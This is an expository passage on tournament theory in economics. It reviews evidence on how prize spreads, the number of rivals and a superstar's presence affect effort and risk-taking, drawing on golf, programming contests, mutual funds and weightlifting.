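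An extra $100,000 in prize money was associated with golf scores 1.1 strokes lower (better) over the four rounds, after controlling for the course, the weather, the player's ability and the strength of the field. That is about 0.4% of a typical score, but a single stroke can decide a tournament.

In an earlier version of their paper, Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1988) argued that professionals do not always play as hard as they can because it is difficult to concentrate through four days of play and weeks of travel. The timing of the effect supports this explanation, since prize money made almost no difference in the first two rounds, when players were fresh. But half the field drops out after the second round, so the later effect could also reflect the remaining players' better chance of a large prize.

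A second test bears more directly on convexity because it compares players in different positions. Finishing second instead of third was worth 4% of the total prize money, while finishing 22nd instead of 23rd was worth 0.1%. On most measures, players whose potential gain from moving up was one standard deviation above average scored 1.0 to 1.7 strokes lower in the final round. This held only for players who had already secured a place on the next year's tour. The others were also competing to keep their places, so they had more at stake than the tournament's prize money.

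Both findings support Lazear and Rosen's prediction that effort rises with the prize spread, but neither is very secure. Players in the same tournament share its weather and course, so the thousands of scores in the first test are not independent, and the result depends on only 39 tournaments. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno used one average per tournament, the estimate stayed the same but was only borderline significant.

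The second test depends on a statistical correction. Players near the lead have more money at stake partly because they have just had three good rounds, and their luck may not last. Ehrenberg and Bognanno therefore predicted each player's early scores and stakes from information such as his season average and the difficulty of the course. Without that correction, many of the estimates changed sign.

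Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited*, found similar effects on the 1987 European tour, but the economist Jonathan Orszag didn't find the prize-money effect when he applied the same model to other golf data. Lynch (2005) describes the wider evidence on tournament theory as mixed.

Competing for an honour may even make performance worse. *Workers May 'Choke' Under Pressure of Non-Monetary Incentives*, from the University of Arkansas, describes a study that compared the same golf tournaments in consecutive years, when prize money was similar but the number of points towards Ryder Cup selection differed. Players did worse when more points were at stake, and those who most needed the points did worst. Points and prize money may have different effects, but a simpler possibility is that high stakes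 of either kind increase both effort and nerves.

### Who enters

Prizes also affect who competes. In the 1984 data, golfers with a secure place on the tour were more likely to enter tournaments with more prize money, and the others were less likely to. Ehrenberg and Bognanno saw this as evidence that players sort themselves by ability, which Lazear and Rosen thought wouldn't happen without entry requirements. But the golf tour had such requirements. It gave recent winners first choice of tournaments, so weaker players may have stayed out of the richest ones because no places were left.

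Medals may attract entrants more than money does. Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy (2025), in *Awards*, cite a study of how awards from the Royal Agricultural Society of England affected competition entry and patenting. The study found that the medals mattered more than the cash that came with them. Cash prizes alone can therefore be a poor guide to how top-heavy a contest looks to people deciding whether to enter.

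The Thermo Fisher contest can't show whether a single prize deters people from entering, because contestants signed up before they knew how the organisers would divide the money. It might, since contestants in both groups, including the eventual winner of the $15,000, said in a survey before the results came out that they preferred ten prizes.

### More rivals for the same prizes

Adding contestants makes each person less likely to win, even if the prizes stay the same. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 programmers who competed in 755 software contests. Random assignment decided whom they competed against, so the programmers in larger contests were comparable to those in smaller ones.

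Most programmers did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials on innovation policy, the least skilled hardly responded to added rivals. The response became more negative as skill rose, then turned upwards near the top of the skill range.

Moldovanu and Sela's model of private abilities predicts this pattern. The table extends the earlier single-prize example from three contestants to six, again with costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

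| Cost of a unit of effort | Effort with three contestants | Effort with six contestants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least able) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 0.07 | 0.001 | −0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| 0.625 | 0.76 | 0.35 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 (most able) | 1.55 | 1.74 | +0.19 |

The least able contestants have no hope of winning against either two opponents or five. Those in the upper middle have a reasonable chance against two but a poor one against five. The most able can still expect to win against five, but they have to work harder because a close rival is more likely. A simple theory of discouragement would predict the fall in the middle but not the rise at the top, so this result is unusually specific support for the model.

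Performance depends on who the rivals are as well as how many there are. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) analyses more than 4.6 million encounters among 16,846 programmers, again with random assignment. On average, programmers did better against people they had a history of rivalry with. More skilled programmers benefited more, while less skilled ones did worse. Nobody changed the prizes in these contests, so the result again suggests that people compete for more than money.

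### Did Tiger Woods make other golfers worse?

In Lazear and Rosen's model, a large difference in ability discourages both workers. In the earlier example, two workers each make an effort of 100, and luck has a standard deviation of 40. If one gains a natural advantage worth 30 units of effort, extra effort by either becomes less likely to change the result, and both cut their effort to about 87.

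The economist Jennifer Brown tested this using Tiger Woods, who dominated golf for much of the 2000s. Her data covered tournaments from 1999 to early 2010, some with Woods and some without, according to Sports Illustrated's *Superstar Effect* (2010). Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* reports that other golfers took 0.8 more strokes over four rounds when he was playing. The estimate accounts for weather, course difficulty, prize money and the distraction of crowds and media.

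The effect was largest among the top-ranked players, as one would expect if Woods reduced their chances most. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports Brown's calculation that Woods would have earned $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million from 1999 to 2006 if his rivals had played as well as usual.

The main difficulty is that Woods chose which tournaments to enter. If he preferred courses that were hard in ways not captured in the data, everyone's scores would have been worse there even if nobody was discouraged. Brown also found that rivals played better when Woods was in poor form. This finding helps because it doesn't depend only on comparing tournaments he entered with those he skipped.

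Connolly and Rendleman (2008) had already developed a model of golfers' scores, which they later used to study Woods's effect on other players, including those paired with him. In a 2014 comment on Brown's paper, they argued that her result wasn't robust because it depended on which observations the sample included and on the omission of some tournaments from her data.

Another challenge comes from a study by Jonathan Guryan, Kory Kroft and Matthew Notowidigdo. Because the tour assigns players to groups almost at random, the study could compare golfers who played alongside Woods with those who didn't. It found no evidence that playing with him made them perform worse. This is good evidence against intimidation at close range, but weaker evidence against Brown's explanation, because every player in the tournament has to beat Woods to win. If his presence discouraged the whole field equally,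 a comparison between groups would not show the effect.

The re-analysis is the more serious objection. An effect of 0.8 strokes is about 0.3% of a four-round score, so small differences between tournaments could create or hide it. The theory may still be right about superstars, but the golf data support it only weakly.

### Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

Most of the evidence so far concerns contestants who choose how to compete before they know how they are doing. A fund manager, however, can check the rankings halfway through the year and change the portfolio. Since the best performers attract much of the new money, a manager who is behind might take more risk to catch up.

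Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility more in the second half than funds that were ahead. According to an article in strategy+business, a management magazine, the pattern was much stronger in the last few years of the data.

They measured volatility with monthly returns, which give only six observations per half-year. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns, and the pattern disappeared. If returns are normal and independent, a volatility estimate from six monthly returns is typically off by about 30%, while one from 126 daily returns is off by about 6%.

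Busse traced the pattern that appeared in monthly but not daily data to autocorrelation, which means that one day's return helps to predict the next. Differences in precision alone wouldn't explain it. Suppose a fund has a daily volatility of 1%. If its daily returns are independent, its monthly volatility is about 4.6%. If good days become slightly more likely to follow good days, with a correlation of 0.1, monthly volatility rises to about 5.0%. Judging by monthly data, the manager would seem to have started gambling, even though the fund was no riskier from day to day.

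Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that sorting funds by their first-half returns creates another bias. Suppose half the funds have a volatility of 20% in the first half and the others 10%, and all return to 15% in the second. In a rising market, the riskier funds tend to be ahead at mid-year. The leaders' volatility then falls by a quarter and the laggards' rises by half, although no manager has responded to the rankings. In a falling market, the riskier funds tend to be behind, so the laggards appear to cut their risk. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz found that managers who were behind did take more risk.

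Other evidence suggests that leaders take more risk too. A study of funds' shareholdings from 1994 to 2005 found that funds with high returns early in the year increased their risk, while those with low returns reduced it. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024) found that the worst-performing hedge funds at mid-year later had volatility 0.2% higher on average than the best performers, but the very best funds also increased theirs.

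A convex payoff doesn't make risk equally attractive to everyone, so these mixed results are less damaging to the theory than they seem. Suppose a fund attracts new money only if it beats the average by more than 10 points, and then gets $1 million for each point above 10. Its manager can take a gamble that is equally likely to add or subtract 5 points.

| Lead over the average before the gamble | Average gain from gambling |
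|---|---|
| 0 points | $0 |
| 7 points | $1 million |
| 10 points | $2.5 million |
| 20 points | $0 |

A fund gains most from the gamble when it is at the bend in the payoff, and gains nothing if it is too far behind to reach it. A simple comparison of winners with losers could therefore find either group taking more risk, depending on where the bend is. Managers at the bottom may also fear for their jobs, and Fang, Ke and colleagues cite work by Alexander Kempf and co-authors which found that this fear restrains risk-taking.

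A change in the payoff itself would be a better test. Fang, Ke and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Kim, which found that funds took less risk between 2000 and 2008 as the relation between rankings and new money became less convex. The theory predicts this, but much else changed in financial markets during those years, including the end of the dot-com boom.

### Weightlifters who are close to a medal

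Risk is easier to separate from performance in weightlifting than in a fund's returns, which reflect both at once. Lifters have to announce the weight before each attempt, so the announcement shows how much risk they chose, and the attempt shows how well they did.

Economists who studied professional weightlifting competitions found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far down the ranking were more cautious. This contradicts the simplest prediction, that people take more risk the further behind they are. It fits the fund example better, because a slightly heavier weight can win a medal for someone in fourth place but probably not for someone in fifteenth.

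Lifters also performed worse than expected when they were near the top, although they had the most to gain from a successful lift. Like the results for Ryder Cup points, this is a problem for studies that use performance to measure effort, because a large prize may make a lifter both try harder and fail.
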